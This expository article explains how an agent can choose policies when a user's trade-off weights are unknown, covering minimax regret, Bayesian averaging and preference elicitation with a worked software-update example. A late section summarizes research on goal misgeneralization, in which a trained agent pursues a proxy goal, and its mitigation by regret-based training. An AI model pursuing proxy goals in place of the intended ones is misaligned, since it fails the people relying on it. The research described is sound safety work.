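# Acting well when a person's trade-off weights are unknown

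## Acting before the user's priorities are known

An agent that works on someone's behalf often knows which goals the person cares about but not how much each goal counts against the others. For example, an agent might keep a firm's software up to date. The firm wants new releases quickly, because they bring features and close security holes. It also wants its systems to stay up, and a hasty update can take them down. The agent knows both goals, but not how much delivery speed the firm would give up for a given gain in reliability. It can ask, but the people who could answer are busy and will put up with only a few questions. Meanwhile new releases keep appearing, and if the agent leaves them uninstalled while it waits, the firm goes without their features and security fixes.

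Consumer software now faces the same difficulty. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes assistants that send emails and make purchases for their users.

### Policies, value vectors and weights

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. The usual mathematical setting for policies is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (which versions the firm runs, which faults are open), a set of actions (install now, test first, wait), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. A discount factor makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. A policy's value is the average total discounted reward from following it.

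*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) studies agents that know everything on this list except the reward. Even its small test case, in which two servers share three units of computing resource, has 90 states and 10 actions, so 900 combinations of state and action each need a reward.

Naming the goals shrinks the unknown a great deal. The agent now receives several rewards at each step, one per goal, which is the situation that *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes as sequential decision making with "vector-valued rewards". Each policy then has a value vector v, its expected score on each goal separately, before any weighting. The user's trade-off weights, written w, are non-negative numbers that sum to one, with one number for each goal. What a policy is worth to this particular user is the weighted sum

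w·v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

for d goals. Only d − 1 numbers remain to find, since the weights sum to one. And because averages and sums are linear, it makes no difference whether the agent weights the rewards step by step or weights the totals at the end. It can therefore work out every value vector before it knows anything about w.

The weighted sum is still an assumption. A user might insist that reliability never drop below some floor, and no fixed set of weights expresses that. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to accept the assumption anyway. It proves that if a person's utility can be any function that never falls as a goal improves, then finding the best outcome for just two people can take an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of goals. The paper also reports an experiment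 in which people traded off six goals of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Fitted weights predicted participants' further answers correctly 82.3% of the time, while language models that had seen participants' answers and written explanations reached at most 79.2%. Only 13 participants had written explanations, so this is modest support. It suggests that weights summarize people's choices reasonably well, but doesn't show that people think in weighted sums.

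### Three ways to update a firm's software

The updating agent has three policies available. Under Fast, it installs every release on the day it comes out. Under Balanced, it tries each release on a few machines first. Under Careful, it waits until other firms have found the faults. The policies' value vectors, with speed first and reliability second, are (10,1), (8,2) and (3,4), and higher is better on both. The two weights sum to 1, so in this example w is the weight on speed and 1 − w is the weight on reliability. Fast is then worth 10w + (1 − w), or 1 + 9w.

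| Policy | Speed | Reliability | Value at weight w | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 1 + 9w | w is above 1/3 |
| Balanced | 8 | 2 | 2 + 6w | w is between 2/7 and 1/3 |
| Careful | 3 | 4 | 4 − w | w is below 2/7 |

The boundaries are the points where two policies tie. Careful and Balanced tie when 4 − w = 2 + 6w, which gives w = 2/7, and Balanced and Fast tie when 2 + 6w = 1 + 9w, which gives w = 1/3. Balanced is best only between these two values, which is 1/21 of the range.

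A policy's regret is how much less value it produces than the best policy for the user's true weights. If the firm's true w is 0.2, Careful is worth 3.8 and Fast 2.8, so Fast has a regret of 1. If the true w is 0.8, Fast is worth 8.2 and Careful 3.2, so Careful has a regret of 5.

A query is a question whose answer gives the agent information about w. Suppose the agent asks whether the firm prefers Fast or Careful, and the firm picks Fast. Fast beats Careful only when 1 + 9w exceeds 4 − w, so w must be above 0.3. The feasible weight set is the set of all weights consistent with what the user has said or shown so far. The firm's answer shrinks it from the whole range to the part above 0.3. Careful cannot be the best policy for any of these weights, so the agent can drop it.

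An agent can also start from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before the user answers any questions. After an answer, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each weighting by the chance that a user with those weights would give that answer, then rescaling the results to sum to one. This gives a new distribution, the posterior. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, included a chance that the user answers wrongly. If every w is equally likely at the start and the firm answers wrongly one time in ten, an answer preferring Fast to Careful raises the probability that w exceeds 0.3 from 70% to about 95%, so weights below 0.3 become unlikely but remain possible.

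Neither kind of agent has to determine w exactly. As Boutilier pointed out, a system can usually make the optimal decision without full knowledge of the user's preferences. Once the updating agent is sure that w is above 1/3, it should run Fast, whether w is 0.4 or 0.9.

### Why the user cannot simply state the weights

Asking the firm for w may not work, because people find it extremely hard to put precise numbers on the strength of their preferences. Decision analysts have known this for decades, and Regan and Boutilier list it first among the reasons why rewards are difficult to specify. Few managers could say that reliability counts for 0.62, even if they can say that Balanced sounds better than Careful.

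Comparisons are easier to answer, but each one reveals little about the weights, and people tire of them. In the heart study, the 26 people who finished needed about 40 comparisons on average to settle six weights, and one needed 74. Those who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average. Zilberstein and colleagues do not report why, so boredom is only the most likely guess. The participants were volunteers from academic communities, and there is little reason to expect a firm's operations staff to be more patient.

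The answers are also noisy. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, including the same six every time. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated comparison changed 6–20% of the time on average. They changed more when the features were evenly split between the patients than when all but one favoured the same patient, and more when the patients scored nearly equally on the person's estimated priorities. Fatigue and wandering attention may explain some of this. Some of it may be reconsideration, in which case there is no single fixed w to discover, and the researchers could not tell the two apart from choices alone. Choosing between kidney patients is very different from scheduling updates, so the percentages may not carry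 over.

The least certain answers tend to concern options of nearly equal value, where a mistake does little harm. At w = 0.3, the three updating policies are worth 3.7, 3.8 and 3.7, so a firm that picks the wrong one loses only about 0.1.

People also mix up what an agent gains now with how well placed it will be later. If the manager sees a log of one week under Careful, with no outages and nothing new installed, they might call the week poor because nothing arrived, or good because the systems are in fine shape for the next month. An agent that treats the second answer as a judgment of that week's scores will infer the wrong weights.

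Experiments suggest that when people choose between short clips of behaviour, they tend to prefer the clip whose moves come closer to the best available ones, rather than the clip that collects more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared these two explanations and found that the first fitted people's choices better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) illustrates the difference with two clips that each collect a total reward of −2, though most readers will still prefer one of them.

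Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, then showed that the criterion people use to judge can be changed. They taught people the rewards of a small delivery game and trained some to judge clips by reward collected and others by closeness to the best play. Their choices shifted accordingly, and in some settings rewording the question was enough to shift them. Designers can therefore use the wording to influence how people judge, but anyone interpreting the answers needs to know how the question was put. The effect of training disappeared when people learned the closeness rule in one game and had to apply it in another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the participants were tired.

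Even a user with a clear w in mind may not foresee how a model trained on it will behave. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, give the example of a user who considers a language model's helpfulness three times as important as its harmlessness. The user sets the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and may then find that the resulting model does not behave as intended.

Training a model with chosen weights also does not guarantee that its behaviour will reflect them. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models on several rewards at once. When one goal was much easier than the rest, the model often pursued it whatever the weights, and raising the weight on the hard goal did not reliably help. Giving the easy reward only after the model had reached a threshold on the hard one worked better, and the model's behaviour then reflected changes in the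 weights more closely.

The updating example can also produce a surprising result. A manager who cares more about reliability than speed might set w = 0.4, leaving 0.6 for reliability. At those weights Fast is worth 4.6, Balanced 4.4 and Careful 3.6, so the manager gets Fast, the least reliable of the three policies, despite giving reliability more weight.

### Weights depend on the scales

The arithmetic is correct, but the weight of 0.6 applies to one point of reliability, and the size of a point is a convention. Suppose the firm had scored reliability in points half as large, so that Fast, Balanced and Careful got 2, 4 and 8. The policies would be the same, but at w = 0.4 they would be worth 5.2, 5.6 and 6.0, and Careful would win. A weight therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed the scale for each goal.

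The British government's guidance for policy analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), warns against deriving weights from importance alone. Its example is a family buying a car. Safety matters enormously to them, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should carry little weight in the choice. The guidance recommends swing weighting, in which people judge how much the step from the worst option to the best option on each goal matters to them.

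For the updating agent, the steps are 7 points on speed (from 3 to 10) and 3 points on reliability (from 1 to 4). If a manager finds the two steps equally valuable, then 7w = 3(1 − w), so w = 0.3 and Balanced is the right policy. If the agent had instead asked how important the two goals were in general, the same manager might well have said "equally", and the agent would have set w = 0.5 and run Fast.

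People are not very good at adjusting their weights to the range of the options. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews studies that measured this adjustment on an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. Two of the studies found averages of 0.34. In Monat's example of what can result, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Stretching that trivial difference over a full scale from 0 to 10 makes the cheapest car the clear winner, although it is no better than either of the others on anything except price.

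Monat prefers to set the ends of each scale from the buyer's wider experience and leave the importance weights unchanged. That may suit people better, but the same review also reports some evidence in favor of the swing method, which scored 0.62 on the index in one study, compared with 0.12 for direct ratings of importance.

A similar problem arises in machine training. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a model earned 0 or 1 for correct format and anything from −3 to 3 for correct use of a tool. With equal weights, going from the worst to the best tool use changes the total reward six times as much as going from incorrect to correct format. *APEX* (2026) likewise warns that goals whose rewards vary more can contribute disproportionately to the training signal. Researchers commonly put every goal on the same range before weighting, as Zilberstein and colleagues did by scaling each of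 their six goals from 0 to 1. This makes the weights easier to compare, but someone still has to decide what counts as 0 and what counts as 1. The updating example uses the original scores throughout so that the meaning of w doesn't change.

### Choosing a policy anyway

If the firm has answered no questions, w could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is Balanced. Bayesian expected utility picks the policy with the highest average value under a probability distribution over the weights, which is Fast if every w is equally likely. The third approach is to train a weight-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes the weights as an input and adjusts its behaviour to them, so the choice can wait until someone supplies the weights.

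Maximin, a more pessimistic rule than minimax regret, picks the policy whose lowest possible value is highest, which here is Careful. Each of the three policies is therefore the choice of some sensible rule, even though the scores and the uncertainty about w are the same in each case.

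## Minimax regret: limiting the worst-case loss

Balanced is the minimax-regret choice because the firm can lose at most 2 points of value by running it, whatever the firm's weights turn out to be. It could lose up to 3 under Fast and up to 7 under Careful. These figures come from a three-step calculation, in which v(π) is the value vector of a policy π and W is the feasible weight set.

- Regret: R(π, w) = max over all policies π′ of w·v(π′), minus w·v(π)
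- Maximum regret: MR(π) = max over all w in W of R(π, w)
- Minimax regret: MMR = min over all policies π of MR(π)

In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) explain minimax regret with an imaginary adversary. The agent commits to a policy, and the adversary then chooses weights, consistent with the user's answers, that make the policy fall as far short as possible of the best policy for those weights. The agent should pick the policy for which this largest shortfall is smallest.

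| Policy | Regret at w = 0 | Regret at w = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Balanced | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Careful | 0 | 7 | 7 |

At w = 0 the firm cares only about reliability, and Careful scores highest, with 4. At w = 1 it cares only about speed, and Fast scores highest, with 10.

The two weightings in the table are enough to find Balanced's largest regret. Balanced falls short of Careful by 2 − 7w and of Fast by 3w − 1. Both are straight lines in w, and Balanced's regret is whichever is larger, or zero where Balanced is best. The regret falls from 2 at w = 0 to zero at w = 2/7, stays there until w = 1/3, and rises back to 2 at w = 1. The maximum of several straight lines is always convex, meaning that it bends only upwards, so its highest point over a range is always at one of the ends.

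With more goals, the feasible set of weights has corners instead of two ends. Before the user has answered anything, d goals give d corners, each with all the weight on one goal. Each answer to a comparison makes a flat cut through the set, which removes some corners and creates others. While there are few corners, the agent can use ordinary planning to find the best achievable value at each one. It then solves a single linear program (an optimisation with only linear formulas, which standard software solves quickly) to find the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

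### What the bound promises

Regan and Boutilier state that if the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, no policy outperforms it by more than δ in expected value, for any reward consistent with what the agent knows. This guarantee doesn't require a prior. Boutilier and colleagues point out that if someone does supply one, δ also limits the average loss. For instance, if every w is equally likely, Balanced loses about 0.95 on average, well below its bound of 2.

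The firm's answers tighten the bound. Once the firm says that it prefers Fast to Careful, only weights above 0.3 remain, and for those weights Fast is never more than 0.1 behind the best policy. The rule therefore switches to Fast, and the bound drops from 2 to 0.1. The agent learns the new bound only after the firm answers, and Zilberstein and colleagues note that the method does not predict how many questions it will take to reach a given bound.

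The guarantee holds only if the firm's answer is correct. If the answer was wrong and the firm's true w is 0, running Fast gives it a regret of 3, thirty times the guaranteed maximum. Regan and Boutilier assumed correct answers and left noisy ones to future work.

Like the weights, the bound depends on how the scores are scaled, because the rule compares regret in reliability points (at w = 0) directly with regret in speed points (at w = 1). If each reliability point were a quarter of the size, the reliability scores would be four times as high. The maximum regrets would then be 12, 8 and 7, and Careful would be the minimax-regret choice.

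### Savage's doubts

The rule descends from work by the statistician Abraham Wald, who suggested in 1939 that a statistician without a prior could reasonably choose the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest (Giocoli, 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) argued that "loss" here should mean the gap between what a person gets and what they could have got had they known the true state of the world. This literature now calls that gap regret. Savage disliked the word because he found it "charged with emotion" and thought it might suggest that people always find out what they missed.

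Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it, and thought it could not be defended categorically. One of the book's examples is an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Either taking or declining the bet could lead to a regret of one stake. Tossing a fair coin to decide halves the worst expected regret, so the rule prescribes the coin toss. Most readers in 1954 would have considered a bet against obsolescence a sound investment. The rule cannot take that judgment into account, because it depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are.

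In another example, which Savage credits to Herman Rubin, the rule sacrifices a noticeable amount of accuracy for very little protection. The task is to estimate how often a coin lands heads, and the loss is the square of the error. The usual estimate is the share of heads so far, and the minimax estimate moves that share slightly towards one half. After 100,000 tosses, the minimax estimate is 0.64% better if the coin is exactly fair, but worse if the true rate is more than about 0.04 from one half.

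Savage was still sometimes willing to use the rule, roughly when the minimax regret is small compared with what other serious options could lose. A friend with a broker's tip may favour a different option, but cannot promise that its loss will stay below the minimax regret. By this test, the updating agent has a good case for preferring Balanced to Careful (2 against 7) and a weaker one for preferring it to Fast (2 against 3). Savage later became more critical, and the preface to the 1972 edition lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

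Boutilier and colleagues defend the rule for a different use, software that makes decisions for many users. There, regret measures the system's uncertainty about a user, not the user's feelings. A reasonable prior over the preferences of a wide range of people is hard to build and awkward to compute with, while upper and lower bounds are easier to obtain. They also report that clients who used automated preference elicitation in procurement objected to the risk of missing savings, even when that risk was low. These clients wanted a guaranteed limit on the loss, which an average cannot provide.

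This reply is fair when the agent has no information about the weights, but weaker when the agent has served hundreds of similar firms and could estimate a prior from them.

### Computing the choice for sequential problems

The updating example lists three finished policies. In a real Markov decision process, the agent has to build its policy from thousands of smaller choices, usually with dynamic programming. This method works backwards from the later stages, picking the best action in each state given the results for the states that follow.

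The adversary has to choose one set of weights for the whole run, so worst-case regret can't be added up stage by stage in this way. Suppose the agent runs Fast for one period and Careful for the next, with the usual scores in each. A firm with w = 0 loses 3 in the first period and nothing in the second. A firm with w = 1 loses nothing in the first and 7 in the second, which is the most that any firm can lose. A stage-by-stage calculation would overstate this maximum as 10, because it would let the adversary use w = 0 in the first period and w = 1 in the second.

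Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the stage-by-stage method is exact if the unknown quantities at different steps are independent. If they are linked, the method overstates the regret and may produce needlessly cautious policies. As a compromise, they let the adversary change the unknowns only once every n steps. In simulations of medical treatment, disaster rescue and underwater navigation, larger values of n lowered the maximum regret but increased solving time. The unknowns in those simulations were costs and transition probabilities rather than trade-off weights, which are an extreme case of linked unknowns because the same w applies at every step.

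Regan and Boutilier avoid the problem by optimising the whole policy at once. They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies, which measure how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of reward times frequency over all state-action pairs, so it is linear in the frequencies. Visits to each state must also equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals, which is another linear condition. Dividing each action's frequency in a state by that state's total recovers the policy.

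The task is now to find frequencies f and the smallest number δ such that

r·g − r·f ≤ δ

for every feasible reward r and every rival policy g. Only the corners of the feasible set matter, as before, but there can be far too many of them. If 50 rewards each have their own upper and lower bound, the set has 2⁵⁰ corners, more than a thousand trillion.

Regan and Boutilier add constraints only as they need them, alternating between two problems. The master problem is a linear program that finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret, δ, over the rewards and rival policies collected so far. The adversary's subproblem then finds the reward and rival policy that give this policy the most regret. If that regret is no greater than δ, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, they add the new reward and rival policy to the collection and solve the master problem again.

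In the updating example, the procedure might start with Fast and an empty collection, so δ is 0. The adversary finds w = 0 with Careful as the rival, for a regret of 3. With only this threat in the collection, the solution to the master problem is Careful, and δ is still 0. The adversary then finds w = 1 with Fast as the rival, for a regret of 7. With both threats in the collection, the solution is Balanced, and δ rises to 2. The adversary cannot find a regret above 2, so the procedure stops.

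In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the gap between the two problems shrank quickly in the early rounds. An agent short on time can therefore stop early and still know the maximum regret of its current policy, which the subproblem has already computed.

The subproblem takes up most of the solving time. It isn't linear, because it multiplies an unknown reward by an unknown rival policy. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair. Solving time grows faster than the number of states, so exact computation is practical only for small problems.

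Letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values turns the subproblem back into a linear program. In random tests, this relaxation changed the minimax regret by well under 10% on average. On the 90-state server problem, each computation took under three seconds. But the relaxed subproblem can underestimate the worst-case regret and never overestimates it, so the reported bound may be too low. Before promising a user the bound, an agent should run the exact subproblem once on its final policy.

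### Nondominated policies

The rival policy the adversary chooses is always the best one for some feasible reward, since any other would produce less regret. Such policies are called nondominated. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, list them in advance. The hard subproblem then breaks into many small linear programs, one for each listed policy. Each finds the reward that gives its policy the greatest lead over the policy being evaluated. On problems with three to seven states, this took about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer method.

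To build the list, their algorithm starts with one nondominated policy and changes its action in one state. If some feasible reward makes the changed policy better than every policy on the list, the algorithm adds the best policy for that reward. It stops when no such change to any listed policy leads to an addition.

The length of the list depends mainly on how many reward parameters are unknown. When the reward depended on two features of the state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies only from about 3 to 11. With 64 states, increasing the number of unknown parameters from two to eight raised the average from 2 to 6,116, and the time to find the policies rose from about a second to 22 hours. The list should therefore stay manageable for an agent with only a few named goals, even if it has to plan for many states.

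A partial list often does nearly as well. On problems with 256 states and six unknown parameters, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Making that list took almost two hours, but the agent can do this before it meets the user. Each later computation took under 0.4 seconds. Regan and Boutilier also prove that if the best policy on the list comes within ε of the best possible value for every feasible reward, then the computed minimax regret is at most ε too low, and the chosen policy's maximum regret is at most 2ε above the true minimum.

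The list can also change while the user is answering. Each answer rules out some rewards, so policies that are no longer best for any remaining reward can be replaced with better ones. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, tried this on a simulated system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. They kept fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies, so that each computation took at most a second, and updated the list during the ten seconds they allowed for each answer. The bound on regret fell to zero with the updated list, but stalled at about 18% of its starting value with a fixed one.

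### Training against an adversary

All of these algorithms need an explicit model of the decision process that is small enough to solve with a linear program. Agents that learn by trial and error can instead aim for low regret by practising on the situations where their regret is highest.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used this idea against goal misgeneralization in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy, a goal that mostly coincided with the intended one during training. In one of their three maze games, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse can score well by learning to run there, but it then ignores cheese placed elsewhere.

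Ordinary training maximises the average score, which hides rare failures. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of the training mazes. Running to the corner then lowers the average score by at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best average can leave the mouse still running to the corner. An adversary who picks the mazes would choose only those with the cheese elsewhere, exposing the mouse's full loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible score on any mixture of mazes.

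They then trained neural networks and tested them on 256 mazes that separate the two goals. Across training runs, they varied the share of such mazes from 0.001% to 10%. The standard method drew training mazes at random from a fixed distribution. The regret-based methods stored the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trained on those, and the more advanced one also randomly edited the stored mazes.

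In two of the games, standard training needed separating mazes to make up about 10% of the training mazes to learn the right goal. In the third, it needed about 1%. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. The advanced method succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, provided it was given the best possible score in each maze.

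That proviso matters because computing the best possible score means solving every maze. A practical system has to estimate it, for example from the agent's highest score so far in that maze. With this estimate, the advanced method did worse than standard training in the third game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The agent rarely reached a high score by luck in that game's separating mazes, so the estimated regret was too low and the method trained the agent on the wrong mazes.

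The uncertainty in these experiments is about which mazes the agent will meet, whereas the updating agent is uncertain about what its user wants. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward for the true goal even in the rare mazes, so the value of the cheese is known. The mouse can also see the maze and adjust its route, so one policy can in principle have no regret in any maze. The updating agent cannot see w, and before the firm answers, every policy available to it has a maximum regret of at least 2. The results are good evidence that regret can guide the training of neural networks, but they don't show much about how well it works when nobody has elicited the weights.

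### When a new option changes the choice

The best-known objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two policies can depend on another policy that the agent never runs. Suppose the updating agent gains a fourth policy, Lockdown, which freezes the systems and installs nothing. Its value vector is (0,10).

| Policy | Regret at w = 0 | Regret at w = 1 | Maximum regret | Maximum without Lockdown |
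|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Balanced | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Careful | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Lockdown | 0 | 10 | 10 | – |

The agent now picks Careful instead of Balanced, even though it rejects Lockdown and the scores of Balanced and Careful haven't changed. Careful is also an odd choice because, with Lockdown available, it is not the best policy for any w. Fast is best when w is above 9/19, about 0.47, and Lockdown is best below that.

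The rule violates a principle that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Removing options can also cause a violation. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three actions, but when one is removed, only one of the remaining two is still acceptable. Maximin never violates the principle, because a policy's lowest value doesn't depend on which other policies are available.

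*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is strictly best in some scenario can be made the minimax-regret choice by adding one suitably designed option. Anyone who controls which options are available can therefore steer the agent. In the updating example, adding a policy worth (12,0) to the original three makes the agent choose Fast, whose maximum regret is then 3, compared with 4 for Balanced.

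However, adding an option that is never strictly best cannot change how the rule ranks the others. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this condition as one of its axioms for a version of minimax regret. *Maximin Safety* (2015) concludes that minimax regret is immune to decoys, such as an inferior product that a shop stocks to make another look good. For example, adding a policy worth (7,1) to the menu changes nothing, because it is worse than Balanced on both goals. Lockdown affects the ranking only because it would be the best option for some firms. Once the firm's answers show that w is above 9/19, Lockdown no longer affects the ranking.

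Until then, a new option can undo a guarantee that the user has already answered questions to get. After the firm said it preferred Fast to Careful, Fast had a maximum regret of 0.1. If Lockdown then becomes available, a firm with w just above 0.3 could get almost 7 from it and only about 3.7 from Fast, so Fast's maximum regret rises to 3.3. Zilberstein and colleagues make the general point that a regret bound for one set of options does not usually carry over to another, whereas an accurate estimate of the weights does.

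They also show how to get such an estimate from minimax regret. They scale the true weights u and the estimate û to length 1, and measure regret over every non-negative direction of length 1 instead of over the available policies. The regret of û is then 1 − u·û, which equals half the squared distance between u and û. To estimate the weights to within 0.1, the agent must reduce this regret to 0.005. That may take more questions than choosing between three policies would, but the estimate stays useful when the available policies change.

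A designer can also make the menu less arbitrary by including everything the agent can do. Regan and Boutilier's master problem already does this, since it searches all valid visitation frequencies, including those of policies that randomise. With Lockdown on the menu, the updating agent would then run Fast with probability 10/19 and Lockdown with probability 9/19, for a maximum regret of about 4.7 instead of Careful's 7. The choice still changes when the agent gains a new ability, but it no longer depends on which options someone remembered to list. A firm might not accept something close to a coin toss between its two most extreme policies.

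Savage discussed the statistician Herman Chernoff's version of the objection. He compared the rule to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys duck instead of chicken. This is absurd for a single shopper, but Savage thought it natural for a banquet committee, which might be about to agree on chicken, learn that goose is available and compromise on duck. The updating agent can be read in the same way if the two ends of the weight range stand for two managers, one who cares only about reliability and one only about speed. With Lockdown available, the reliability manager has much more to complain about under Balanced, and the agent moves towards Careful in response.

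Savage answered differently for a single user with one fixed w, saying that nobody claims the rule finds the best option. It is a rule of thumb for cases where people cannot say what "best" means. If a method ranked options the same way on every menu, and always ranked one option above another when it was better however the uncertainty turned out, using that method would in practice amount to assigning probabilities to the unknowns.

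## Bayesian expected utility: averaging over possible weights

An agent can also assign probabilities to the weights openly and, by the Bayesian expected utility rule, run the policy with the highest average value. If E stands for the average under the agent's probabilities, the score of a policy π is

E[w·v(π)] = E[w]·v(π)

The two sides are equal because the value vector v(π) is fixed, so averaging the weighted sums gives the same result as averaging the weights first. The probabilities therefore affect the choice only through the average weights, E[w]. An agent unsure about the weights acts as if it were certain that the average weights were the true ones.

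If every w is equally likely, the average is 0.5. Fast then scores 5.5, Balanced 5 and Careful 3.5, so the agent runs Fast. The scores would be the same if the agent were certain that w is 0.5, or if it thought the firm was equally likely to care only about speed or only about reliability. In the second case the agent would still run Fast, even though Fast is the worst of the three policies for a firm that cares only about reliability.

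Minimising average regret leads to the same choice, because the best achievable value for each w doesn't depend on which policy the agent picks. With every w equally likely, the average regret is about 0.45 for Fast, 0.95 for Balanced and 2.45 for Careful. These figures differ by the same amounts as the scores.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the result for Markov decision processes. They studied agents that infer rewards by watching an expert. A fixed policy's value in each state is a linear function of the rewards, so the best policy for the average reward also has the highest average value. The agent can therefore plan once with the average reward instead of once for every reward it considers possible. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts their proof to a more general setting.

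### When uncertainty changes the choice

The result assumes that the agent will learn nothing more about the weights. If agents can still learn, two with the same average weights may have good reason to act differently. Suppose the firm can say without error whether it prefers Fast or Careful.

| Belief about w | Average value if the agent acts now | Average value if the firm answers first |
|---|---|---|
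| Certainly 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, equally likely | 5.5 | 5.95 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 5.5 | 7 |

In the middle row, the firm picks Careful with probability 0.3, which lowers the average w to 0.15 and makes Careful worth 3.85. It picks Fast with probability 0.7, which raises the average to 0.65 and makes Fast worth 6.85. The average over both answers is 5.95.

If waiting for the answer loses the agent 1 point, only the agent in the bottom row should wait, because the answer adds more than 1 point only in that row. This expected gain is called the value of information. The off-switch game, a model of when a machine should let a person shut it down, relies on the same effect.

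A related problem comes up in training language models, because users who make the same request may want different things. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, note that standard training over a distribution of rewards often produces average, unspecialised behaviour. They instead draw several responses at a time and count only the best one under each possible reward. If m rewards are equally likely and each favours a different response, the only optimal policy gives each of those responses with probability 1/m. This makes sense if someone will later pick the best response, and their choice also provides new information.

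### Updating on an answer

To learn from an answer, a Bayesian agent needs a prior and a model of how people make mistakes. The usual choice is the logistic model, in which the probability that a user with weights w prefers policy A to policy B is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(w·v_A − w·v_B)))

β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. At β = 0 the user answers at random, and as β grows the answers become almost perfect. Errors are most likely when the options are nearly equal in value, which fits the kidney experiments better than a fixed error rate does. Ramachandran and Amir use the same exponential form to model an expert who usually, but not always, picks the best action.

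Suppose the agent considers five values of w equally likely, β is 1, and the firm says that it prefers Careful to Fast. Careful leads Fast by 3 − 10w, so Bayes' rule gives this update:

| w | Prior | Chance of this answer | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 88% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The average w falls from 0.5 to about 0.21, and the agent switches from Fast to Careful.

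How far the average moves depends on β. With β at 0.5, the same answer lowers the average only to 0.29, and the agent runs Balanced. With β at 0.25, the average is 0.39, and the agent stays with Fast. A designer who misjudges how carefully people answer can therefore get the wrong policy even when the person answers correctly.

The agent can also handle contradictory answers. If the firm is asked again and now prefers Fast, an agent that treats both answers as strict facts has no feasible weights left. The Bayesian agent with β = 1 gets an average weight of 0.32 and runs Balanced. Contradictory answers are most likely from a firm that is nearly indifferent, so the agent concludes that w is probably close to 0.3.

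With more goals, the posterior rarely has a simple formula. Ramachandran and Amir draw random samples from it and average them. This approximate average is enough for planning with their method.

### Chajewska, Koller and Parr on prenatal testing

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, built a complete system of this kind for a medical decision. Two tests, chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis, could detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome early in pregnancy, but both raised the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raised it more, but was more accurate and available earlier. The system had to recommend a test, or none, and then advise whether to end the pregnancy after each possible result.

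At the time, clinicians routinely recommended testing to all women over 35. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about having a child with Down's syndrome and about miscarriage. Asking for all her preferences was impractical because the model had 108 possible outcomes.

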